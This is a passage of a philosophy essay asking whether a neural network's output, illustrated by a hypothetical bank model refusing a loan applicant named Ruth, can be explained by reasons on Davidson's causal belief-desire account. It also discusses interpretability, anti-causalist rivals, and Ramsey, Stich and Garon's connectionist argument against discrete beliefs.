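# Reason explanations of AI outputs and the causal belief-desire account

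## Reasons, causes and neural networks: the background

A reason explanation explains what someone did by citing the reasons for which she did it, as in "She sold the car because she needed the money." According to Donald Davidson's theory, a leading one in philosophy, such explanations work by citing a belief and a desire that caused the action. People now also ask why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced a particular output. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the answer can be a reason explanation, and whether it can be one in Davidson's sense.

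Ruth, a hypothetical applicant, asks her bank for a £15,000 loan. The bank passes her record to a model, a program trained on the bank's past loans. The model returns a refusal, and Ruth asks why.

One possible answer is that repayments on Ruth's existing debts already take up half of her income. That fact counts in favour of refusing her, and would do so even if nobody at the bank had noticed it. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or a belief, whether or not anyone acted on it. Normative reasons can conflict. If Ruth has banked there for twenty years without trouble, that counts against refusing her, and the bank has to weigh the two.

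Another answer is that she missed two credit card payments last spring, and the decision was based on this. If a human loan officer had made the decision, nobody would find this answer puzzling. It gives the officer's motivating reason, the consideration in light of which the officer acted, whether or not it was a good one. A motivating reason can also be a reason that favours the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it, and the government may act for that reason. Or it may act because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

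Or the answer may be that a fault in the data feed caused the model to receive Ruth's income as zero. The fault is a mere cause of the refusal, because it doesn't support refusing her and no one would refuse a loan in light of it. People may still loosely call it "the reason" she got no loan, just as they call a flat battery the reason a car won't start, and this usage causes a good deal of confusion in discussions of AI.

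The distinction between the last two answers is subtle. Suppose a loan officer had read the same faulty record, seen the zero, and refused Ruth because she had no income. The officer's motivating reason would be that Ruth had no income, even though this is false. The encyclopedia gives the similar example of Othello, whose motivating reason for killing Desdemona is that she has been unfaithful, though she has not. The faulty feed led to the officer's false belief, as Iago's lies led to Othello's. (Philosophers dispute whether the officer also had a normative reason. Objectivists say no, since only the facts count; perspectivists say yes, since refusing was reasonable given the information the officer had.) The question about the model is whether it refused Ruth on the ground that she had no income or only turned one number into another.

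Some philosophers add explanatory reasons as a separate kind. The officer's belief that Ruth has no income explains the refusal, but the officer took Ruth's lack of income, not the belief about it, to favour refusing. Others treat the belief, together with a desire, as the motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some apparent disputes in this area arise because writers use "motivating reason" for different things. Here the term means the consideration a person acts on, and the belief is a state of that person.

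### Beliefs, desires, and where they are when idle

Belief and desire are the standard examples of what philosophers call propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a proposition, or roughly what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. People can have different attitudes toward the same proposition. The loan officer believes that Ruth will repay, her brother doubts that she will, and Ruth hopes that she will.

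Philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit, a notion explained in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*. If a belief doesn't match the world, the belief is at fault, but if a desire doesn't match, the world has to change. If the bank lost money this year, an officer who believes it lost none is mistaken, while one who desires that it lose none is merely disappointed. "Desire" here covers any attitude that favours an outcome, including goals and preferences, which Davidson calls a "pro-attitude". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that, on the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. That definition already mentions belief, and beliefs and desires explain actions together. An officer who believes that Ruth will default, but does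 not care whether the bank loses money, has no motive to refuse.

The distinction also matters for machines. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) uses his own lending example to point out that a system that believes members of some demographic group are often denied loans is very different from one that has this as its goal. The proposition is the same in both cases, so finding only the proposition inside a system would not show whether it was a belief or a goal. Both attitudes also come in degrees. A degree of belief is called a credence, so someone who thinks rain has one chance in four has credence 0.25 in rain. The model at Ruth's bank may well produce a number between 0 and 1 for the chance of default. That number looks like a credence, but whether it is one depends on what having a credence requires.

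A person can also have an attitude that is not currently active. The encyclopedia entry on belief mentions Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought in mind. He has this standing, or *dispositional*, belief all along, and it becomes *occurrent*, or active, when he sees a plaid tie. Likewise, the loan officer believes even in her sleep that missed payments are a bad sign. The active attitude seems to matter most in explaining what she did on Tuesday at ten, because it is the one at work when she reads the file. However, stored attitudes may be causes of another sort. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Fred Dretske a contrast between triggering causes, which set off a piece of behaviour, and structuring causes, which make the trigger have that effect rather than another. A standing desire to quench one's thirst is a structuring cause, and getting thirsty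 is the trigger.

Chalmers suggests where to look for the two in an artificial neural network: active attitudes in the activations, stored ones in the weights.

### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a long calculation done in stages, called layers. The input, such as Ruth's record, goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple further step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The neurons' results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer, and so on to the output. The weights stay the same for every applicant, but the activations depend on the input, so Ruth's record and her neighbour's produce different patterns.

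Engineers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They start with random weights and run the network on examples with known answers, here past loans and whether the borrower repaid. A formula, the training objective, measures how far the outputs are from those answers. A procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. The resulting network can be accurate and still contain no written rule such as "refuse if two payments missed". If it follows any such rule, the rule is spread across many weights that no person chose. The engineers also apply the objective from outside the network. The objective shapes the network, but this doesn't settle whether the finished network contains anything like a goal.

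Researchers who look inside usually look for features, the properties that a network represents. The working assumption of much of this research is the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents a feature as a *direction* in the space of its activations. A layer with a thousand neurons has a space of a thousand dimensions, and each input picks out one point in it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes the activations of a layer as a weighted sum, which for an input x one can write as

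a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ

Each φ is a feature's direction, fixed by training, and each f(x) is a single number that measures how strongly that feature is present in the input x.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and represents "missed payments" along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "new in the job" along (0.6, −0.8). If Ruth's record has the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, the activations are 2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0.6, −0.8) = (2.2, 0.4). Each activation mixes the two features, so neither neuron alone gives the strength of "missed payments". Anyone who knows the direction can recover that strength by multiplying 2.2 by 0.8 and 0.4 by 0.6 and adding the results, which gives 2. This is a distributed representation, in which a pattern across multiple units holds a piece of information and each unit also helps to hold other information.

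Real layers encode far more than two features. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a point with a position along thousands of directions at once, and uses this picture to explain how a network groups things. Different cats all score high on features such as furriness and pointy ears, so their points lie close together and form a "cat" region.

It is unsettled how much of what a network represents takes the form of linear features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, on which linear features are the best representation of every concept, from a weaker version, which has better support. Simple classifiers can read many concepts off the activations of many models, and researchers can change a model's behaviour as intended by adding a single direction to its activations. The meaning of "feature"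 is also unsettled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines it broadly as any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside the network. On this definition, what counts as a feature depends partly on what the researchers had in mind. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), one of the field's main difficulties is telling an account of the real computation from a story that people have imposed on it.

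An active feature, such as "missed payments", is less than a belief because it is closer to a word than to a sentence. Chalmers points out that when the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

The bank could be using any of three sorts of system. A classifier takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "approve" or "refuse", usually with a score. It has no other output, so somebody else must tell Ruth why she was refused. A language model is also a neural network, but it is trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. It can refuse Ruth in a polite paragraph, and if she asks why, it will produce another paragraph, which may or may not report what led to the first. A language-model agent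 is a language model inside a loop that lets its outputs have effects. It can retrieve Ruth's bank statements, query the credit bureau, compare her with other applicants, write the letter and file it. An agent's refusal comes at the end of a series of steps, which resembles a person's conduct much more than a single score does.

### Explanations for Ruth and explanations for researchers

Chalmers uses *explainability* for explanation directed at ordinary people, especially users and those affected by a decision. This kind of explanation is mostly nontechnical. He uses *interpretability*, in its narrower sense, for the often very technical explanation directed at scientists who want to know what a system is doing. Interpretability research can be behavioural, studying only inputs and outputs, or mechanistic, studying the network's weights and activations.

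Ruth wants an everyday explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed over 250 social science publications on how people explain things to one another. He found that people ask why one thing happened *instead of* another. Ruth wants to know why the bank refused her when it approved her brother, who earns less. People also expect one or two causes, picked out of a possibly endless number, and find a cause more satisfying than a statistic. "Applicants like you default 30 per cent of the time" would not satisfy Ruth unless someone also told her why they do. An explanation is also part of a conversation, and the explainer fits it to what she thinks the other person already believes.

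None of this means that Ruth expects *reasons* from a machine. But Miller cites an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) says that a person who asks for an explanation of an algorithm's decision expects to hear the reasons for it, and that a system which appears to give them may come to seem a fit target for blame. People may expect reasons whether or not anything in the system can meet that expectation. A page of weights would fully answer some researcher's question without answering Ruth's.

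### The question in two parts

One question is whether AI outputs have reason explanations at all, that is, whether a model ever produces an output in light of some consideration, or whether there are only causes, of which the faulty feed is an unusually plain example. A second question is whether such explanations, if they exist, come down to a belief and a desire that caused the output. A person could answer yes to the first question and no to the second because she thinks that reasons explain in some other way. She could also believe that models have inner states much like beliefs and desires, but doubt that these states produced the output in the way that acting for a reason requires. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks a related question, whether an account of explainable AI should be modelled on human motivating or explanatory reasons. If so, the account could adopt an existing philosophical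 theory of those reasons.

Two people who agree about every weight and activation in the bank's model can still disagree about whether it refused Ruth for a reason. Beliefs and desires are usually supposed to be mental states, and whether AI systems have mental states is highly controversial. Chalmers proposes to avoid this question with a broader class of attitudes, "models" and "goals", that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat set to 70 degrees plausibly has a goal in this sense. Philosophers also disagree about what believing is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, some hold that a believer must have the right kind of internal representation, while others hold that the right pattern of actual and potential behaviour is enough. On the second view, nobody needs to look inside the network to find out whether it has beliefs. In an older dispute about human beings,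 anti-causalists influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe deny that giving someone's reason is a way of naming a cause.

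## The causal account of acting for a reason

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in 1963 were anti-causalists. They held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" explains Gilbert's kneeling without naming a cause of it. Davidson's paper of that year, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", argued against them and did most to end this consensus. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as still dominant. Davidson (2001), *Essays on Actions and Events*, reprints the paper with later essays that correct it in several places. These corrections matter as much as the original paper for applying the account to a machine.

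### The belief and the desire

Suppose again that a human loan officer refused Ruth because of her missed payments. Davidson holds that this reason explains the refusal only if it lets us see something the officer saw, or thought she saw, in refusing. We need to know what about refusing appealed to her, not just that it did. So whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a pro-attitude toward actions of a certain kind, and she believes that her action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the *primary reason*. The officer wants to avoid loans that lose the bank money, and she believes she is avoiding one by refusing Ruth.

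A pro-attitude can be a moral principle, an economic prejudice or a sudden urge, and a person can have one without judging the action worth doing. Davidson imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, who doesn't think it worth doing even at the moment he gives in. People rarely state both the pro-attitude and the belief when they give a reason. Someone who says she is pulling up weeds because she wants a beautiful lawn need not add that weeding helps.

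Davidson's first condition on primary reasons contains a detail that is easy to miss. In slightly simplified form, a belief and a pro-attitude are the primary reason for an action A, *under a description d*, only if

- the agent favours actions that have some property F, and
- the agent believes that A, described as d, has F.

The account mentions a description because one action can be described in many ways. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. AI outputs have many descriptions too. When the bank's model returns 0.81, it also refuses a loan and perhaps ruins Ruth's summer plans. Someone who offers a reason for the output has to say which of these the reason is meant to explain,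 and the system must in some way represent the output as fitting that description.

The belief and the pro-attitude also make the action look reasonable from the agent's side. We can write them as premises: it is desirable to avoid a loss, and refusing Ruth will avoid one. Davidson says that every reason explanation justifies the action in this thin sense, because the agent could see something to be said for it. The officer need not have recited the premises to herself, as long as she had attitudes from which she could have reasoned to the refusal, given time and awareness of them. In 1963 Davidson thought that the premises entail a conclusion about the action. He later gave this up to leave room for moral conflict and for people who act against their own best judgement.

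### Having a reason and acting on it

The main argument for bringing in causes starts from the fact that an agent can have two reasons for an action and act on only one. Suppose that the officer also has a grudge against Ruth's brother and believes that a refusal will upset him. She now has two belief-desire pairs that favour refusing, but she may still have refused only to spare the bank a loss. Both pairs fit the refusal equally well, so fit can't be what makes this true. Davidson's answer is that the pair concerning the bank's loss caused the refusal and the pair concerning the grudge did not. His second condition is therefore that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

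Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm. Once we learn that he is nearing a turn, knows he ought to signal and knows how, we understand the movement as signalling. Davidson replies that all of this could be true and the driver could still have raised his arm for another reason, such as to wave to a friend. The pattern includes a reason and an action but leaves out the relation between them that we wanted to understand.

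This is an argument from the lack of an alternative, and Davidson presents it as one. The causal scheme is the only one, he thinks, that promises to account for the "because" in "she refused because she wanted to spare the bank a loss". A rival theory would have to supply its own account of that word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reports that philosophers call this demand "Davidson's Challenge". *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that Davidson cannot meet it with causation alone. To explain why the officer acted on one reason *rather than* the other, he must add that one was motivationally stronger, and his opponents can say the same. That does weaken the argument. But the opponents then have to explain what makes one reason stronger than another, if not its greater power to move the agent. (They can't simply say that it is the reason she thinks better.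 People sometimes act on the reason they think worse.)

### Whether a belief is the sort of thing that causes

Davidson's critics also had arguments that reasons could not be causes, and some of these reappear in discussions of AI.

One objection to the causal account is that beliefs and desires are lasting states, whereas causes are events. Davidson replies that we often name states as causes, as when we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. Some event must also set off the collapse, but actions have triggering events too. A driver signals, for example, when he notices his turn coming up. In a trained network, the weights could be the lasting states and the activations the triggering events, much as Chalmers suggested.

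Melden argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that a desire to signal is not logically distinct from signalling, so the desire cannot cause the signalling. Davidson replied that two events can be distinct even when their descriptions are logically linked. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause. Similarly, the word "sunburn" mentions the sun, but the sun and the burn are separate things.

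Others objected that people usually know their own reasons without gathering evidence, which isn't how we learn about causes. Davidson grants that such knowledge is odd, but he doesn't think it infallible. Someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, can be wrong about which motive led to the act.

Melden also feared that if desires caused our conduct, we would be helpless victims of what goes on inside us. One might similarly think that a model can't have refused Ruth for a reason, because its weights and her record made it do so. Davidson replied to Melden that the causes of an action can include states of the agent that are also the agent's reasons. If he is right, showing that an output has a cause isn't enough to show that it lacks a reason.

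### Causation "in the right way"

A belief and a desire can favour an action and cause it without being the reason for it. In an example from Davidson's 1973 essay "Freedom to Act", a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. Both of Davidson's conditions seem to hold, but the climber did not let go for a reason, or even intentionally.

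In a second example, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses by a wide margin, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman fired for a reason, but it seems he did not intentionally kill his victim by firing.

The case of the pigs seems easier to handle. We could require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned, and the gunman had no plan for pigs. That requirement doesn't help with the climber, because the problem in his case arises between his attitudes and the movement of his hand. Davidson argues that it also doesn't help to add a step in which the belief and desire first cause the climber to *want* to loosen his hold. We would then have to ask how they caused this new want, and how the want moved his fingers.

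Most later repairs concern the part of the causal chain inside the agent. Many causalists now place an intention between the belief-desire pair and the action. Michael Bratman argues for this on the ground that people can want an end and know the means without being settled on acting. Someone may want clean teeth and believe that she must see a dentist to get them, but still stay at home until she intends to go. Davidson also came to accept intention as a state in addition to belief and desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele proposes that forming the intention must be the immediate cause of the action, so that nervousness cannot intervene between the two.

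Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith look instead at how the movement would vary under different conditions. A climber who lets go on purpose would move his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and would change what he was doing if he noticed that a safety latch tied the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hands don't respond to such things. Harry Frankfurt and Kieran Setiya add that a desire must guide the movement throughout, not just start it. The test of varying the conditions applies to both a language-model agent and the bank's classifier. It is easier to see how guidance would apply to the agent, which can change course between steps, than to the classifier, which returns its score in a single pass.

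Davidson himself despaired of spelling out the right way for beliefs and desires to cause an action. He argues that a complete list of the conditions would amount to a law that an agent acts intentionally whenever they hold, and he thought there was no strict law of this kind in terms of belief and desire. Even a person who wants an end and believes she knows the best means may fail to put the two together, and so do nothing.

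Philosophers draw different lessons from this failure. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, proposes abandoning the repairs and building a theory of action on control. *Reasons and Action Explanation* argues that causal theories fail to account for how an agent is guided by her reasons, and that this difficulty threatens every theory of action, so giving up causation may not be enough to escape it. Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, thinks that Davidson misdiagnosed the trouble. On Stueber's view, a state is a reason only because of how it fits with the rest of the person's mind, whereas "in the right way" suggests a local feature of a pair of mental states, or of the brain states that realise them. If Stueber is right, researchers could trace a single causal path through a brain or a network in full detail and still not know whether they had found a reason.

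### One event, two vocabularies

Causation seems to need laws, and our talk of reasons supplies hardly any. This objection to treating reasons as causes led Davidson to develop his account much further than the others did. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré had pointed out that when we cite a threat to explain why someone did something, we don't imply that he would do it again in the same circumstances.

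Davidson agrees that there is no accurate law about threats, but he denies that a causal claim requires a law stated in the same terms. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages. Some law covers the two events, but it is stated in quite different terms.

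In "Mental Events" (1970) he turned this reply into a theory of how mind and body are related. It starts from three claims:

1. At least some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes.
2. Where one event causes another, the two fall under a strict law.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

The claims seem to conflict because the first two appear to imply the laws that the third rules out. Davidson reconciles them by separating events from descriptions. One event causes another however we describe them, but a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. Suppose the officer's noticing the missed payments caused her finger to press a key. The second claim implies that some strict law covers the noticing and the key press, and the third implies that this law can't be stated in mental terms. Davidson thinks that only physics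 could be a system complete enough for strict laws, so the law must be physical. The noticing therefore has a physical description, so it is a physical event. Davidson calls this view *anomalous monism*. It is a monism because the events are all of one sort, and it is anomalous because no strict law connects mental kinds with physical kinds.

The third claim carries most of the weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the form of the laws that he rejects:

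for every x, x is in mental state M if and only if x is in physical state P.

A sentence of this form might happen to be true without being a law. In an example the encyclopedia adapts from Jaegwon Kim, the only red things in a room are ripe tomatoes and cherries. Everything red in the room is therefore edible, but it doesn't follow that a green book there would be edible if it were red. A law has to support conclusions about such hypothetical cases.

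Davidson argues, though he concedes he has no proof, that mental and physical terms can't figure together in a strict law because we apply them on different grounds. What we take a person to believe depends on what else we take her to believe and want, so new evidence about her desires can make us revise our view of her beliefs. We must also find her reasonably consistent overall to understand her at all, as interpreters do with a stranger's speech. Nothing in physics corresponds to this demand for rationality. If "she believes that Ruth will default" were tied by law to a state of her neurons, that state would settle whether she believed it, even when the belief made nonsense of everything else she said and did.

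The argument is compatible with rough generalisations. If a certain mental state has usually gone with a certain physical state, he says, this is often a good reason to expect it to do so again. The argument therefore allows neural or computational evidence for what a system believes, but it rules out an exact and exceptionless mapping between mental and physical states.

Many critics doubted whether anomalous monism gives the mental any real causal role. Kim argued that if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, the physical properties do all the causing, and the fact that an event is also a *belief* seems to add nothing. One could say the same about a network whose arithmetic already fixes its output. Davidson answers that events cause events, but not *in virtue of* any of their properties, including physical ones. Stueber thinks this reply is consistent but gives up too much.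 He points out that scientists ask why the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* can cause ulcers in the acid of the stomach, as well as what caused a particular person's ulcer, and the first question is about properties. He therefore rejects anomalous monism but still holds that reasons are causes, so one can evidently accept the 1963 account without the theory of mind Davidson later added to it.

### What "reduce" might mean

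People who ask whether Davidson reduces reasons to causes may have quite different claims in mind.

They may mean that reason explanations are a kind of causal explanation. Davidson accepts this, and it is the thesis of his 1963 paper. Reason explanations differ from other causal explanations in that the causes also make the action look reasonable from the agent's point of view.

People who say that beliefs are physical may mean that each kind of belief is a kind of physical state, so that a description of neurons could replace "believes that Ruth will default". Davidson rejects this, although he thinks that each particular mental event is a physical event. He accepts only the weaker claim that two events can't differ mentally if they are alike in every physical respect. Stueber notes that, on Davidson's view, these physical respects include a person's causal relations to her surroundings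 as well as her internal state. This would matter for two copies of one network used in different places.

Or they may mean that rational fit is just causation, so that a belief and desire favour an action if and only if they tend to cause it. Davidson rejects this too. The officer's grudge fits the refusal but doesn't cause it, and the climber's attitudes cause his hand to open but aren't his reason for opening it. Davidson also denies that a desire is just a disposition to perform the actions it favours, as solubility is a disposition to dissolve. Desires also show themselves in feelings and in actions they do not favour.

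### The case against causes

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is the source of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most important rival to causal theories. Anscombe identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. She also holds that someone who acts intentionally has *practical knowledge* of what she is doing. The officer knows that she is refusing Ruth without having to watch her own hands. Her understanding of what she is doing makes those movements a refusal. It is therefore the "formal" cause of the action, which makes it the kind of thing it is, rather than an earlier event that sets it off.

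Davidson took much from Anscombe, including the idea that an action is intentional only under a description. The officer's two reasons remain a difficulty for Anscombe's view. The officer may know that she is refusing Ruth and still be wrong about whether prudence or the grudge moved her, and it is hard to see what she is wrong about if not a cause. Nor would Anscombe's view make it easier for a machine to count as acting for a reason, since the machine would need to know what it was doing, and to know it in the special way Anscombe requires.

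Teleological theorists such as George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that a reason explanation names the goal of an action, and that explaining by goals is not a form of causal explanation. They answer Davidson's Challenge by appealing to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. In an example from Guido Löhrer and Sehon, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. She would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had not been healthy, so she ate it for her health. Löhrer and Sehon say that these facts about what she would have done depend on the goal-directed structure of her action, not on causes inside her.

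A causalist will ask why the facts hold, and will expect the answer to mention what was operating in Mary. The test also fails if taste is a reserve motive. Suppose Mary eats the asparagus for her health, but would have eaten it for the taste had it been unhealthy. The test requires that she would not have eaten it if it had not been healthy, which is false here even though health was her reason. The test could be refined to exclude such cases, but the obvious refinement is to ask which motive was operating when she ate, and that is very close to asking for a cause.

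Sehon also argues that if everyday psychological explanations were causal, everyday psychology would reduce to physical science, which it does not. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, replies that many of these explanations are causal, though in a different sense from those of physics, and that there is no reason to treat physical explanation as the basic kind. Davidson would also reject the inference from causation to reduction, but his reason would be anomalous monism, which holds that mental events can be causes even though psychology does not reduce to physical science.

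In *Practical Reality* (2000), Jonathan Dancy objects that the reasons people act for are not psychological states. The officer's reason for refusing Ruth is that Ruth missed two payments, which is a fact, or at least a supposed fact, about Ruth and not part of the officer's psychology. Dancy is right in the sense of "motivating reason" used here. A causalist can accept this and add that the consideration moves the officer only because she believes it. As Davidson says, your stepping on my toes doesn't explain my stepping on yours unless I believe that you did it, and the belief explains my action even if it is false. False beliefs are awkward for Dancy. If the officer refuses Ruth for having no income, and Ruth has one, there is no such fact to explain the refusal. Dancy accepts that a reason explanation can cite something that is not the case, which most philosophers find hard to reconcile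 with the usual idea that an explanation must be true.

In *Action explanation and its presuppositions*, O'Brien (2018) concedes more to Davidson than the others do. Causalists assume that the states that explain an action have both causal and rational features. She examines what people take for granted when they ask for and give reasons, and argues that where the rational features explain, the causal features are only presupposed. A presupposition is something a person takes as settled in asking a question. For example, someone who asks "Who ate the cake?" presupposes that somebody ate it. On this view, someone who asks why the officer refused Ruth already assumes that the officer's state of mind caused the refusal, and wants to learn what seemed to the officer to favor refusing. Since the causal features don't do the explaining, O'Brien concludes that the explanation isn't causal.

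If she is right, Davidson's thesis about explanation is false, but this does little to support explaining an AI system's output by its reasons. The causal facts would still have to hold before anyone could sensibly give such an explanation. That presupposition is usually safe for a human officer but is in doubt for the bank's model, and if it is false, a question about the model's reasons has no good answer.

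### Conditions for an AI output

On the causal account, the bank's model refused Ruth for a reason only if it meets all of the following conditions.

1. **Belief.** The system believed something about the output under some description, for example that refusing this loan would avoid a loss.
2. **Desire.** The system itself favoured outputs of that kind. It is not enough that the bank did, or that the engineers chose a training objective that rewards them.
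3. **Rational fit.** The belief and the desire together make the output reasonable, by the system's own lights, under the description that we are trying to explain.
4. **Causation.** That belief and that desire produced the output, perhaps by way of an intention. If the model held both but Ruth's postcode settled the matter, they were idle, like the officer's grudge.
5. **Causation in the right way.** They produced it as reasons. They did not set it off by some accident of the machinery, as the climber's thoughts loosened his grip.

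Davidson's view of belief makes the first condition more demanding than it looks. On this view, a state is a belief only because of its place among many other beliefs and desires, so a system could not have just one belief. The model could not believe that Ruth will default unless it also had many beliefs about things like loans, money and borrowers.

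## Whether distributed representations leave room for separate beliefs

Davidson's account also requires that one of a system's many beliefs can produce an action while others play no part in it. A neural network may not be able to meet this requirement, because each of its weights helps to store many pieces of information. The best-known argument that some networks can't meet it is in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They were writing about human memory, and their network had only twenty-one units, but Chalmers lists the paper as a classic discussion of whether language models have propositional attitudes.

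Connectionism is the attempt to explain cognition with neural networks, and folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. An eliminativist about some kind of thing holds that it doesn't exist. Most of us are eliminativists about witches, because we can explain crop failures without them. But a theory can be badly wrong about things that do exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling these cases apart. They think the answer depends on how different the new theory's entities are from the old one's, which is a judgement call.

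Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that if networks of a certain kind are the right account of human belief and memory, then there are no beliefs. They take no position on whether the networks are the right account. A reader who is certain that people have beliefs can therefore accept the conditional and deny that the networks are the right account.

### What everyday explanations assume

Ramsey and colleagues use the name *propositional modularity* for three claims that they find in folk psychology. Beliefs and desires are

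- *functionally discrete*, so that a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay as they are,
- *semantically interpretable*, so that each has a content, such as that there is a dog nearby, and
- *causally active*, so that they produce other attitudes and, in the end, behaviour.

Henry could wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. This is compatible with Davidson's point about needing many beliefs, because Ramsey and colleagues agree that Henry could never have had this belief without knowing a good deal about cars, keys and refrigerators. They claim only that someone with the necessary background can gain or lose a single belief. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks this is slightly too strong. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring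 him. People may therefore gain and lose beliefs in small clusters, but she accepts the rest of the claim for the sake of argument.

The most important example for reason explanations is Alice, who goes to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it there. She also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be in. According to folk psychology, either belief-desire pair or both could have caused her to go, and which did is a question of fact. Perhaps she went only because she wanted to see her assistant, although she would otherwise have gone to send e-mail. Davidson used the same thought to show that reasons are causes. Ramsey and colleagues use it to show what kind of causes they would have to be. Alice's desire to send e-mail must be a state that can be present without causing her to go, even when her desire to see her assistant does.

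Inference works in the same way. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

### A network that sorts sixteen sentences

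Psychologists' older models of memory fit this picture easily. In a semantic network, for example, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can erase one node without changing the others. A search can also end without reaching the node for "cats have paws", in which case that proposition plays no part in the search.

Ramsey and colleagues built a neural network, Network A, to do a similar job. It has sixteen input units, one output unit and four hidden units between them. They coded each proposition as sixteen zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute, so that "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The training set had ten truths, such as "Fish have gills", and six falsehoods, such as "Cats have gills". They trained the network with backpropagation, a standard procedure for adjusting weights, until the output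 was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood. The trained network also gave the right answer for two propositions outside the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights. It also has five biases, which are constants added to the totals of the hidden and output units. These 73 numbers store everything the network has learned about sixteen propositions, and none of them is specific to one proposition.

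Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the new fact would be one more node. But Networks A and B differ in many places, and no particular difference corresponds to the fact about eggs.

They conclude from this that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in one of the network's answers. Each answer draws on many weights, and each weight carries information about many propositions. Not every weight affects every answer, since "Dogs have fur" sets eight of the sixteen input units to zero and the weights leading from those units then contribute nothing. But the weights that do contribute also carry information about other propositions. Alice's case requires a distinction between active and idle beliefs, and they find nothing in the network to support one.

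Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a kind, a group about which we can generalise. Networks A and B both store this information, as would indefinitely many others with slightly different training, but Ramsey and colleagues conclude that these networks share no feature that a theory of networks could describe and use in a generalisation.

They limit the argument to networks in which storage is widely distributed and individual hidden units don't stand for anything recognisable. The network must also be a model of cognition itself, rather than of the machinery that carries out a process better described in other terms. Without this last restriction, a defender of beliefs could say that beliefs exist at a higher level of description, as sentences exist in a word processor although nobody would find them by looking at its transistors.

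### From shared weights to idle beliefs

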